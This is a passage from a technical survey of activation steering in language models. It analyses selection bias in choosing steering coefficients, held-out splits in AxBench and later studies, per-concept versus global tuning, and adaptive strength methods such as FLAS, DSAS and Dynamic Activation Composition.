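where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates and h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences. With equally good factors, h² is 0 and the result is 0.46 again. If the true scores vary as much as the noise does, h² is 0.5, σ rises to 0.38 and the bias falls to 0.32.

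A researcher who tests only one coefficient still has this problem if they report it only when it appears to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a single change that is harmful by one standard error. In the trials where the change looks beneficial anyway, the measurement is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors, which would be 0.41 points with five prompts per coefficient.

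Averaging over many concepts does not remove the bias either, if each concept has its own coefficient. Suppose a benchmark tunes 500 concepts separately under the assumptions of the first example. Each concept has an expected error of +0.46, so the average is also expected to be 0.46 too high. Averaging reduces only the random variation, and the resulting standard error of about 0.007 would make the score look far more accurate than it is. If the benchmark instead chose one factor for all 500 concepts, the bias would be only about 0.02, because each factor's average would be computed from 2,500 answers.

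### How AxBench divides its instructions

Wu and colleagues tune each AxBench concept separately, so the benchmark needs this protection. It takes 500 concepts from published labels of sparse-autoencoder features and steers at four sites, two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the procedure is:

1. Draw ten instructions at random from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of general requests for testing chat models.
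2. Generate an answer of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at each of 14 factors.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini grade every answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and take the harmonic mean of the three grades.
4. Choose the factor with the highest average on five of the instructions.
5. Report the score of that factor on the other five.

Wu and colleagues choose a factor separately for each method that uses one. Prompting and fine-tuning have no factor to choose, so the prompted and fine-tuned models just answer the test instructions, which gives every method the same number of scored answers. The appendix lists the 14 factors for one variant of autoencoder steering: 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100.

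The average test scores, out of 2, include these:

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
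| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

LoReFT and LoRA are fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer toward it.

Without the split, the ranking could have been different. The gap between prompting and ReFT-r1 is 0.35, which is smaller than the bias of 0.46 in the simple example, and only ReFT-r1's score would have been inflated by reporting results on the selection instructions. The real bias would probably have been smaller than 0.46, since the 14 factors differ in quality and the random errors in their scores are partly correlated, but it could still have exceeded the gap of 0.07 between difference in means and sparse autoencoders.

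Wu and colleagues also plot how the average grades change with the factor. For every method, a larger factor always lowers relevance to the instruction. The concept grade rises and then falls at the earlier layer of each model, but rises more or less throughout at the later layer. ReFT-r1 has the highest concept grade at any given level of relevance. These curves are smooth because they average over hundreds of concepts, whereas the curve used to choose the factor for a single concept rests on five answers per factor and can be very ragged.

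### What five selection prompts leave unsolved

Holding out five instructions makes the reported score unbiased for the chosen factor, but it doesn't ensure that the factor is a good choice. The table below extends the 14-factor example to factors whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.27. All figures are in points above the average factor's score.

| Selection prompts | Winner's score on those prompts | Winner's true score | Best factor's true score |
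|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

With five selection prompts, a fresh test lowers the reported gain from 0.65 to 0.32, the correct value for the selected factor. But the grid contained a better factor, and the method loses 0.13 points by not selecting it. *Valuing Winners* likewise separates the error in the selected option's estimate from *regret*, the loss from picking the wrong option. Only more selection prompts or a less noisy judge would reduce that loss, since more test prompts would just make the 0.32 estimate more precise.

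A researcher who tests coefficients on only a few prompts can easily choose the wrong one. If two coefficients have true scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and their errors are independent, a researcher using five prompts will choose the worse one about 30% of the time. This falls to 15% with 20 prompts and 5% with 50.

The problem is probably worse for AxBench's weaker methods. The grades are whole numbers, so the harmonic mean for an answer is either 0 or at least 1. The autoencoder's average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of its test answers scored zero. If the best factor for some concept succeeds on 30% of instructions, it has a 17% chance of scoring zero on all five selection instructions, and would then look no better than a useless factor.

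AxBench's scores therefore measure each steering method together with a coefficient search on five prompts. They are a fair estimate for someone who will also tune on five prompts, but probably too low for someone who can tune on 50. The small split doesn't lower prompting's scores, so it somewhat favors prompting.

Part of the noise comes from the judge. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at its default temperature of 1.0, so the same answer can receive different grades. Averaging several grades per answer would reduce this noise without generating any new text, but it would not reduce the noise from differences between instructions.

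### The same split with different scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, also divided ten instructions per concept into five for choosing among 14 factors and five for evaluation. They argue that AxBench made sparse autoencoders look poor partly by steering with unsuitable features. Their *output score* measures how much steering with a feature raises the probability of the words linked to it, and they drop features for which it is low. On Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

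| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The second row uses the same features as the first, so the filter cannot have caused the difference between their scores. At layer 31, this difference is three quarters of the total rise from 0.140 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues report an improvement of two to three times relative to AxBench's figures. Relative to their own unfiltered result, the strictest filter multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

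Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because of different instructions or an unstable judge. Wu and colleagues had not released their instructions, so Arad and colleagues drew new ones from separate datasets for text, math and code. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.

Another likely cause is the order of averaging. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the three grades for each answer, while Arad and colleagues first average each grade over the five test instructions and then take the harmonic mean of those averages. Averaging first never gives a lower score and usually gives a higher one.

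The two studies also used different methods to choose the factor. Arad and colleagues chose the factor with the best ratio of concept words to perplexity in the generated text, after excluding factors that produced too many concept words, and used the judge's grades only for evaluation. This keeps the judge's quirks from affecting the choice, but the chosen factor may not get the best grades.

The filter adds another round of selection. A stricter threshold leaves fewer features, so the scores in the lower rows cover only some of the concepts. At layer 20, the score falls when the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.01, then jumps at 0.1, which suggests that noise or the changing set of features affects the scores. Choosing the threshold with the highest test score would reintroduce some selection bias, even though the factors were chosen on separate instructions.

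### Keeping related questions together

*Playing Devil's Advocate*, the study of sycophancy, divides a larger pool of 300 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Each question appears twice with the answers in opposite order, because unsteered Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. The split keeps both versions in the same half. Otherwise, the tuning half would contain near copies of the test questions, making the test less independent than it looks.

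The study repeats the coefficient search with five random seeds and fixes the value that wins most often, so that one lucky draw is less likely to decide the coefficient. It then tests that value with three further seeds. Within each seed, the tuning and test questions do not overlap, but a question from one seed's test set can appear in another seed's tuning set. A reconstruction from the released code found 19, 18 and 22 such questions in the three test sets of 150. Tuning therefore never used 85–88% of the questions in each test set, and the study calls its benchmark "largely held-out". The study has not measured how much the overlap affects the results.

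The effect is probably small, since the study chose among only eight nonzero coefficients and at most 15% of each test set influenced the choice. At the fixed coefficient, the Skeptic vector's effect on Gemma averaged −0.711 across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.013. But three test sets of 150 questions from a pool of 300 must share questions, so this spread understates how much the result could change with a completely new set of questions.

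### Rebuilding the vector after choosing α

Splitting the data three ways leaves fewer examples for building the vector. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* avoids most of this loss. Of its 600 scenarios, it reserves 300 for testing and uses the other 300 as follows:

1. Build a preliminary vector from 180 scenarios.
2. Choose α on the remaining 120.
3. Rebuild the vector from all 300, keeping α fixed.

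The final vector uses every training example, and neither building the vector nor choosing α uses the test scenarios. But α was the best value for a slightly different vector. Vectors built from more examples tend to be shorter because they contain less noise, so the same α will steer a little less. If noise makes up 10% of the squared length with 180 examples, that noise falls by two fifths with 300, and the vector becomes about 2% shorter. This difference is negligible here but could matter for vectors built from a handful of examples. Rescaling the new vector to the old length would remove it.

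An α chosen this way may not work on the test scenarios, but keeping the test data separate makes a weak result visible. When the study combined steering with a detailed prompt to move Gemma toward Danish survey answers, it selected an α of 0.06 for one kind of vector and 0.54 for another. On the test scenarios, the distance to the Danish answers fell from 2.14 to 1.63 with the first and only to 2.09 with the second. Neither improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

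The study estimates its uncertainty by resampling the 300 test scenarios 10,000 times. α stays the same in every resample, so the intervals describe how well that α works. They don't account for the chance that a different set of 120 validation scenarios would have led to a different α. To account for it, the researchers would have to resample the validation scenarios as well and choose α again each time.

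### Cross-validation in a reassessment of sparse autoencoders

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) present what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. For every feature they test, they generate answers to 20 instructions at each of 20 strengths, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. A footnote makes clear that they choose and score the strength on different instructions, using *cross-validation*. They divide the instructions into four parts, choose the strength on three of them and score it on the fourth. Each part serves as the test once, and they repeat the whole procedure ten times with new divisions.

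Jørgensen and Hansen therefore use every instruction for both selection and testing, but never for both in the same round. Each choice uses 15 answers per strength, three times as many as in AxBench. If they had instead reported the best average over all 20 instructions, the bias would have been up to 0.25, according to the simple formula with a standard deviation of 0.6.

The ten repetitions make the result depend less on how the instructions happened to be divided. They all use the same 20 instructions, so they can't show what would happen with a different 20. The result estimates how well a feature steers after someone has tuned its strength on 15 instructions. It doesn't measure performance at any single strength, because the strength selected may differ across the feature's 40 rounds.

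Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, and they present choosing a strength for each feature as a change. But Wu and colleagues state in the AxBench paper that they choose the factor independently for every concept. Both studies therefore tune separately, so separate tuning cannot explain the higher scores.

The features and their labels are a more plausible explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topic tags of posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as high as AxBench's published results for LoRA, though still lower than prompting did. Prompting scores also rose, possibly because a label such as "baseball" is easier to follow than AxBench's automatic descriptions. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead steered with 100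 random features and kept the existing labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's.

Their matching procedure has its own settings, which they tuned using steering results from seven of the 11 sites at layer 32. Cross-validating the strength does not remove any bias from that tuning. The fairest evidence comes from layer 17 and the other four sites at layer 32, which they did not use for tuning.

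### Getting more from a small set of prompts

AxBench could use its ten instructions better without generating more text, because it already has answers to all of them at every factor. It could choose the factor on the first five instructions and score it on the second five, then do the reverse and average the two results. This would double the number of test answers and lower the standard error for one concept from 0.27 to roughly 0.19, though each choice would still rest on only five instructions. Choosing on nine instructions and testing on the tenth, repeated so that each instruction is the test once, would improve the choices too.

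Swapping also shows how stable the choice is. If the two halves select factors of 1.6 and 2.0 for a concept, it hardly matters which is used, but if they select 0.8 and 20, five instructions were too few to select a factor reliably. A benchmark could report how often the halves agree, which it cannot measure if it selects on only one half.

Cross-validation can go wrong when nothing is retrained between rounds. In the standard version that Seldin describes, a researcher computes each setting's average score over all the held-out parts, then picks the setting with the best average. With a fixed steering vector, that average is the same as the average over all the prompts, so reporting it for the winning setting would bring back the entire selection bias. The researcher has to choose the setting separately within each round, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure.

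A statistical correction is an alternative to holding data back. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes one that gives valid confidence intervals for the best-scoring candidate and adapts to the amount of selection bias. It allows any dependence between the candidates, which suits coefficients tested on the same prompts. Such a correction could help interpret a study that has already selected its coefficient on the full evaluation set, as the steering study SteerScope does. With five prompts per concept, though, a valid interval would probably be very wide.

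A team that only needs a good coefficient and doesn't plan to report a score has no reason to hold out any data. *Valuing Winners* points out that using the whole dataset makes sense when only the choice matters.

### Keeping the test data fresh

Prompts labelled as a test set can still end up influencing the choice of method. Seldin gives the example of a researcher who tunes one method on validation data, dislikes its test result, tunes a second method the same way and adopts it because it does better on the test. The second method's test score is biased because the test data helped to select it. The same happens when a steering team tries another layer or a new recipe for the vector after seeing a disappointing test result.

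The bias from choosing on test data depends on how many test answers each comparison uses. Suppose a team picks the best of ten equally good methods by their average scores over 2,500 test answers, as many as AxBench has at each site. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the winner's average would be about 0.02 too high. With only five answers, it would be about 0.41 too high. Reusing a large test set to compare a few methods is therefore a minor fault, but using it to tune every concept separately is a serious one. When many decisions remain open, holding back a third set of prompts until the end avoids the problem.

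Fixing the coefficient before the test is also not enough if the researchers decide afterwards which results to include. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that three "critical" role vectors (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) achieve on average 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. These averages leave out two other critical roles the study tested, Scientist and Contrarian, because they needed opposite signs on the two models. The study publishes the omitted results and lists the narrowing among its limitations, so readers can calculate the averages for all five roles, which are 59% and 92%. Writing down the vectors, layers, coefficients and exclusion rules before running the test would have settled which average to report.

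## One coefficient per concept, one for all, or one per prompt

A study that steers toward many concepts can choose a separate coefficient for each one (*per-concept tuning*) or a single coefficient for all of them (*global tuning*). Some methods set the strength for each prompt or even each token. Finer tuning always scores at least as well on the selection data, but whether it helps on new prompts depends on how much data each choice is based on.

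### Why finer tuning never lowers the selection score

Suppose a researcher tests three factors on two concepts and gets these average scores:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Concept B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |

Per-concept tuning picks factor 1 for concept A and factor 3 for concept B, which gives an average of 1.2. Global tuning picks factor 2, which has the highest average of any single factor, 0.8. The steering vectors and the answers are the same in both cases.

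Global tuning can never come out ahead on the selection data. If S_k(α) is the score of concept k at factor α, and there are K concepts, then

(1/K) Σ max S_k(α) ≥ max (1/K) Σ S_k(α)

where each maximum is over α and each sum is over the concepts. The global factor is one of the options for every concept, so each concept's own best factor scores at least as high. The two sides are equal only if a single factor is best for every concept. Methods whose concepts need very different factors gain the most from per-concept tuning, which is how PCA overtook contrastive activation addition when Xenos and colleagues gave each emotion its own strength.

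The same argument applies to prompts within a concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests 512 concepts with five questions each. GPT-4o marks every answer 1 or 0, and each question's score is its highest mark across all coefficients. This can greatly inflate the overall score. If steering succeeds independently 30% of the time at each of five coefficients, at least one coefficient succeeds on 83% of the questions. Running the same coefficient five times would also give 83%. A user could get this result only by generating all five answers and having a judge pick one.

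On new prompts, per-concept tuning can do worse than global tuning. Suppose a benchmark has hundreds of concepts and only two factors, 1 and 2. A factor of 1 is better for 80% of the concepts, and a factor of 2 is better for the rest. The better factor always has a true score of 1.0 and the worse one 0.8. Global tuning averages over so many answers that it reliably picks 1, which scores 0.96 overall. Per-concept tuning would score 1.00 if it never made a mistake, but with few prompts it often picks the wrong factor. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, and the errors are independent, the averages are:

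| Selection prompts per concept | Per-concept, selection data | Per-concept, new prompts | Global, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With five prompts, per-concept tuning appears to beat global tuning by 0.11 but is actually worse by 0.02. It overtakes global tuning at about 13 prompts per concept. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, and it would be lower if concepts differed more or if the errors of the two factors were correlated. A researcher with few prompts can start from the global factor and change it only for concepts where another factor is clearly better.

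### What each kind of tuning measures

Per-concept tuning, which AxBench uses, shows what a method can do once it is calibrated. That is the relevant result for a team that wants to steer one behavior and has the resources to test it. To choose a factor for each new concept, AxBench tries 14 factors on five prompts, which takes 70 answers and 210 grades.

SteerScope tunes globally, using one factor per method. Global tuning comes closer to the results a user would get for a new concept with no scored examples. Measuring those results properly requires choosing the factor on some concepts and testing it on others. AxBench scales its factors by each concept's largest observed activation, so even applying a shared factor would require texts in which the new concept appears.

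Sharing one factor across concepts sacrifices little performance if steering works over the same range for most of them. Fan and colleagues found that the working range varied substantially between concepts and less between prompts, so most of the benefit of finer tuning may come from giving each concept its own strength.

A strength picked without tuning is also more likely to work for some kinds of concept than for others. On Gemma-2-2B with difference-in-means vectors, Fan and colleagues report success rates of 12% for formatting concepts such as emojis, 27% for personas and topics, and 30% for conversational behaviors such as asking a clarifying question. These rates cover all the strengths tested, including those that don't work, so they reflect both how wide the working range is and how often steering succeeds within it.

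SteerBoost, which searches for a strength for each prompt, also beat a strength chosen for each concept on training prompts. Some of the difference arose because SteerBoost could try up to 20 answers per prompt, while the per-concept strength was limited to one.

### One fixed setting for every concept

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, present a method called FLAS that uses the same strength setting for every concept. It replaces the steering vector with a small network that reads a written description of the concept and the model's current activations. The network moves the activation in N steps:

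h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, t_k, c)

Here c is the description, t_k = kT/N is the time at step k, and v is the displacement the network computes. The *flow time* T serves as the coefficient. If the network always returned the same vector v, the N steps would add Tv, which is ordinary steering with α = T.

During training, Jin and colleagues draw T at random between 0.5 and 2, so the network learns to work at a range of strengths. They use three steps and train on about 16,000 concepts. At test time they set T = 2 for every concept and prompt. They call this "a stronger evaluation setting" because choosing the best strength for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to that choice.

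Even with T fixed, the displacement can differ between concepts, because the network sets its size and direction from the description and the activations. FLAS in effect does the calibration during training. A new concept needs no scored examples, but someone first has to train the network on thousands of other concepts.

The scores below are harmonic means, on a scale from 0 to 2, for steering at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. HyperSteer, an earlier method, uses a large network to produce a steering vector from a description.

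| Method | Training concepts, 2B | Training concepts, 9B | New concepts, 2B | New concepts, 9B | How the strength was set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 | T = 2 throughout |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 | No strength to set |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 | HyperSteer's own protocol |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | – | – | Best of 14 per concept |
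| Linear-AcT, one layer | 0.144 | 0.270 | – | – | Best of 11 per concept |

Jin and colleagues ran Linear-AcT themselves, using five prompts to choose its strength for each concept. They copied the other baseline scores from AxBench and the HyperSteer paper. FLAS beat ReFT-r1 and Linear-AcT even though both methods used a separate strength for each concept. Its lead is far too large for a different tuning rule to explain.

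The comparison with prompting is less certain. AxBench has not published its list of held-out concepts, so Jin and colleagues drew their own, and the scores for new concepts come from different sets. They also let FLAS generate up to 256 tokens, while AxBench's limit is 128. A longer limit may raise scores. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores of prompted models rose with the length limit for almost every model tested. These differences probably don't explain all of FLAS's 0.253 lead on the 2B model, but they could easily explain its 0.022 lead on the 9B model.

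The choice of concepts alone can move the average by more than 0.022. When Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on 500 new concepts with the 2B model, it averaged 1.003, and resampling showed that a random set of 100 would usually average within 0.038 of that. Choosing T on the test concepts would have had a similarly small effect, with a bias of at most about 0.03 if T = 2 had been the best of eight values on the same 100 concepts.

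Jin and colleagues also split the variation in FLAS's scores into two parts. The averages of different concepts had a standard deviation of 0.24, while scores for different prompts within a concept had one of 0.43. Each concept average covers ten prompts, so noise between prompts alone would give the averages a standard deviation of about 0.14. Subtracting the squares leaves a standard deviation of about 0.20 for real differences between concepts. With five prompts, the score of each candidate T would have a standard error of about 0.19, so tuning T for each concept on so few prompts could easily pick a worse value. But the breakdown covers only T = 2, so it can't show whether some concepts would do better at another setting.

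Using a fixed strength hurts FLAS less than it hurts most methods because FLAS works over a wide range of strengths. On the 2B model, its concept score kept rising up to T = 4, where it reached 1.33 with fluency still about 0.85. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1, difference in means and Linear-AcT all collapsed at high strengths. The best fixed T still depends on training. In versions of FLAS trained on 500 or about 1,900 concepts, raising T substantially increased the concept score, so T = 2 may be too low for a network trained on less data.

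### Whether different kinds of concept need different factors

Using one factor for each kind of concept would be a compromise between per-concept and global tuning, since each choice would be based on answers for many concepts. The evidence for this comes from RePS, a method introduced by Wu, Yu and colleagues that trains a vector to make the model prefer an answer with the concept over an ordinary answer.

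Wu, Yu and colleagues plot score against factor separately for AxBench's three genres of concept (text, code and math). They report that scores differ significantly between genres. This doesn't show that each genre has its own best factor, because one curve can be lower than another and still peak at the same factor.

They suspect that the training data cause the difference. AxBench takes the training instructions for math concepts from math datasets but tests every concept on general requests. A vector trained on arithmetic problems may work poorly on a request for travel advice. For the newer Gemma-3 models, they therefore drew all training instructions from the general text pool. If they are right, a separate factor for math would partly make up for a badly trained vector, and better training data would fix the problem more directly.

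They also plot the factor selected for each concept, and the values vary. This is consistent with concepts needing different factors, but selecting the factor on five prompts would produce some variation even if all concepts shared the same best factor.

A "global" factor applies only to a given method on a given model. The study tests factors from 2 to 50 for vectors on Gemma-2, from 20 to 400 on Gemma-3, and from 0.2 to 5 for LoRA and LoReFT.

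Like FLAS, RePS trains at randomly chosen strengths. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that this made scores vary much less across training settings such as the learning rate. Training this way may also widen the range of factors that work for each concept, so that sharing one factor across concepts would lower scores less, but their finding is not evidence of that.

### Setting the strength for each prompt or token

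A fixed coefficient steers a sentence that already shows the behavior as strongly as one that does not. Several methods instead compute the strength while the model runs. For instance, *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) draws the strength from a distribution that depends on how similar the steering vector is to a concept vector for the prompt.

Three other methods compute the strength more directly. *In-Distribution Steering* limits it by the distance to normal activations. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, base it on how much steering would change the next token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS, use a classifier to detect unwanted content. All three still leave settings for the researcher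 to choose:

| Method | A new strength for | Settings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| *In-Distribution Steering* | Each token and layer | Distance limit, share of variance kept, threshold for using a layer |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | Each generated token and property | Trial strength, maximum strength, share of probability considered |
| DSAS | Each token and layer | Overall strength, number of components kept, threshold for using a layer |

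#### The largest strength within the normal range

*In-Distribution Steering* calculates the largest allowed α using a distance limit, which it sets so that 95% of the activations from prompts showing the behavior fall within it. Before measuring distance, it compresses the activations to a few directions that account for 40% of their variance, because distances mean little with thousands of dimensions and few examples. It steers only at layers where the steering vector separates the two groups of prompts well, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 0.7.

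The study uses these three values for every model and behavior, so a new behavior needs examples but no sweep. However, the values themselves involved some tuning. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, keeping 30–42% of the variance worked best, and performance fell when the layer threshold rose above about 0.8. The chosen settings are within the ranges that did well on some of the same tasks.

The main score is the share of failures that steering corrects. If 40% of answers show the behavior without steering and 70% with it, the score is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. If steering makes the behavior less common, the score is negative and gives the share of successes lost. In open-ended writing, *In-Distribution Steering* scored higher on average than contrastive activation addition on all six models. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.64, against 0.33 and 0.36 for contrastive activation addition with coefficients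 of 1 and 1.5. Its perplexity was somewhat higher, at 4.60 against 4.13 and 4.48.

The study tried only those two coefficients for contrastive activation addition. On Gemma-2-2B, *In-Distribution Steering* steered about 2.6 times as strongly as a coefficient of 1 on hallucination, and about four times as strongly on a test of preferring immediate rewards. Some of its advantage may therefore come from steering harder, and a fixed coefficient of 3 or 4 might have closed part of the gap. On open-ended refusal, a coefficient of 1 did slightly better than the adaptive method on two of the three smallest models and clearly better on the third. It also gave lower perplexity on all six models.

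Steering that adapts its strength to each token can also fail badly if it depends on a constant that doesn't suit the task. The study compared its method with MERA, which steers harder the further an activation is from a set threshold. The researchers calibrated that threshold on spam messages and used it everywhere. On refusal with Llama-3.1-8B, every answer that had been right without steering became wrong with MERA, and perplexity rose to 27.5.

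#### How much steering would change the next token

Scalena and colleagues first tested simpler schedules on Mistral 7B. Steering only the first token toward Italian produced just one Italian word. When asked to name two desert biomes, the model began with "Due" (Italian for "two") and then continued in English with "to the arid climate". Steering every token equally kept the model in Italian, but high strengths produced nonsense. The best strength also depended on the property. A coefficient of 1 was enough for Italian, French and Spanish, but Chinese needed more. Even mild steering for formality raised perplexity.

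Their method, Dynamic Activation Composition, therefore chooses a strength for each token as the model writes:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities without steering and with a trial strength of 2.
2. From each set, keep the most probable tokens up to a total probability p_top, then combine the two lists.
3. Rescale both sets of probabilities over the combined list and measure the KL divergence between them.
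4. Use that number as α, with a maximum of 2.

Suppose the list contains only one English word and one Italian word. Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 without steering, and trial steering reverses them. The divergence is 1.76, so the method steers strongly. Once the answer is in Italian, the unsteered probabilities may be 0.1 and 0.9, and trial steering may change them only to 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is then 0.02, and steering almost stops.

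Scalena and colleagues found this pattern in practice, with α usually falling sharply after the first few tokens. When they steered for a language and either unsafe or informal content at once, the method gave the best balance of control and fluency in most cases. They chose the strengths of the simpler schedules for each property, so the comparison was reasonably strong, although it covered only one model.

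The method removes the need to tune α for each property, but the trial strength still depends on the length of the vector. Doubling the vector's length should halve α, but it also doubles the size of the trial intervention, which usually increases the divergence and therefore the α that the method chooses. The value of p_top matters too, since considering more tokens gave weaker steering at the start. The main results use 0.4, although 0.5 was best across all tasks. The method is also slow, because every token requires an unsteered run, a trial run for each property and a final run at the chosen strength.

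#### Steering only where the behavior appears

DSAS adds a gate to an existing steering method. At each layer, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a classifier to tell unwanted text, such as toxic sentences, from neutral text. They need only 32 examples of each. The classifier gives every token a number g between 0 and 1, and for ordinary steering the update becomes

h ← h + g(h) · λ · v

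A token that looks neutral has a g near 0 and barely changes, while one that looks toxic is steered at nearly the full strength λ.

Since λ applies to all prompts, DSAS still needs a sweep. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested values from 0 to 10 for every method and compared the whole curves of toxicity against quality. They also report the lowest toxicity each method reached while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%:

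| Model | No steering | Contrastive activation addition | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

They chose each λ by the toxicity it produced on the test prompts. This makes all the steered results look slightly too good, but they applied the same rule to every method.

DSAS does well here because the quality tests use harmless text. The gate stays mostly closed on Wikipedia articles and exam questions, so raising λ doesn't change the results much. The tests don't measure how readable the text is when the gate opens. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas with λ = 2. Its continuation of a story about a banana-loving monkey became a confused passage about text files, while its continuation of a story about an old man in a forest stayed normal. This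 trade-off may be acceptable for an application where most requests are harmless.

The number of components and the layer threshold matter less than λ. Using five components worked about as well as using more. The threshold was 0 for toxicity and 0.75 for bananas, but scaling the gate at each layer according to the classifier's accuracy made the threshold unnecessary and gave nearly the same trade-off at a larger λ.

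A gate is less useful when the aim is to add a concept to every answer. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained two kinds of gate for their vectors, one that computed a factor for each token and one that chose one from a fixed list. They also tried schedules that changed the strength over time and a probe that switched steering on only when the concept was weak. None gave more than a slight gain. One likely reason is that AxBench requires the concept in every answer, so there is no text that a gate should leave unsteered.

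### How many tries prompting gets

AxBench tries 14 steering coefficients for each concept but only one prompt. GPT-4o-mini writes that prompt from the concept's description, so it is specific to the concept, but the benchmark doesn't tune it on scored answers.

A single prompt is therefore most comparable to steering at a fixed setting, as in FLAS, because both need only a description of the new concept. Steering with the best of 14 factors is more comparable to using the best of 14 prompts.

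A few extra prompts could change a close result. Suppose the true scores of 14 prompts for a concept have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and their measured scores are as noisy as in the earlier examples. Choosing the prompt that scores best on five instructions would raise the true score by about 0.06, almost three times FLAS's lead over prompting on Gemma-2-9B. Jin and colleagues' published examples suggest that some prompts could be improved. For the concept of numbers and their formatting, the generated prompt led the model to compare caring for a wooden table to "a number's precise digits", and the judge gave the response no credit for the concept. A second prompt that asked for measurements and numbered steps might have done better.

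Researchers also tune steering methods before choosing a factor. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched 72 combinations of training settings for each method on Gemma-2 and 168 on Gemma-3. They gave the competing training methods equal budgets but didn't search over prompts in the same way. However, their length limit for Gemma-3 favored prompting, because they tested several limits and chose the one at which prompted models scored highest, 768 tokens.

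Prompting still beat RePS vectors in five of six settings, by 1.547 to 1.269 on the largest model. This result is more convincing because steering had extra attempts.

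## Whether a chosen strength holds on new data and tasks

Every method of choosing the coefficient relies on particular prompts and quality checks. Raj tested how often a coefficient chosen this way still works on new questions, on abilities not used in tuning, and in open-ended writing.

### Choosing a strength within a capability budget

Raj steered seven behaviors in Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Each behavior had separate questions for building the vector, choosing the setting and testing that setting. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions respectively, while corrigibility had only 204, 68 and 68.

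Every question offers two answers, and the behavior score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior. The *gain* is how far steering moves this score in the intended direction. Raj tuned strengthening and weakening separately, which gives 56 cases (four models, seven behaviors and two directions). The procedure for each case was:

1. Choose the layer on behavior alone. At each candidate layer, add the largest gain from any positive coefficient to the largest gain from any negative one, and take the layer with the highest sum.
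2. At that layer, measure how each coefficient changes accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
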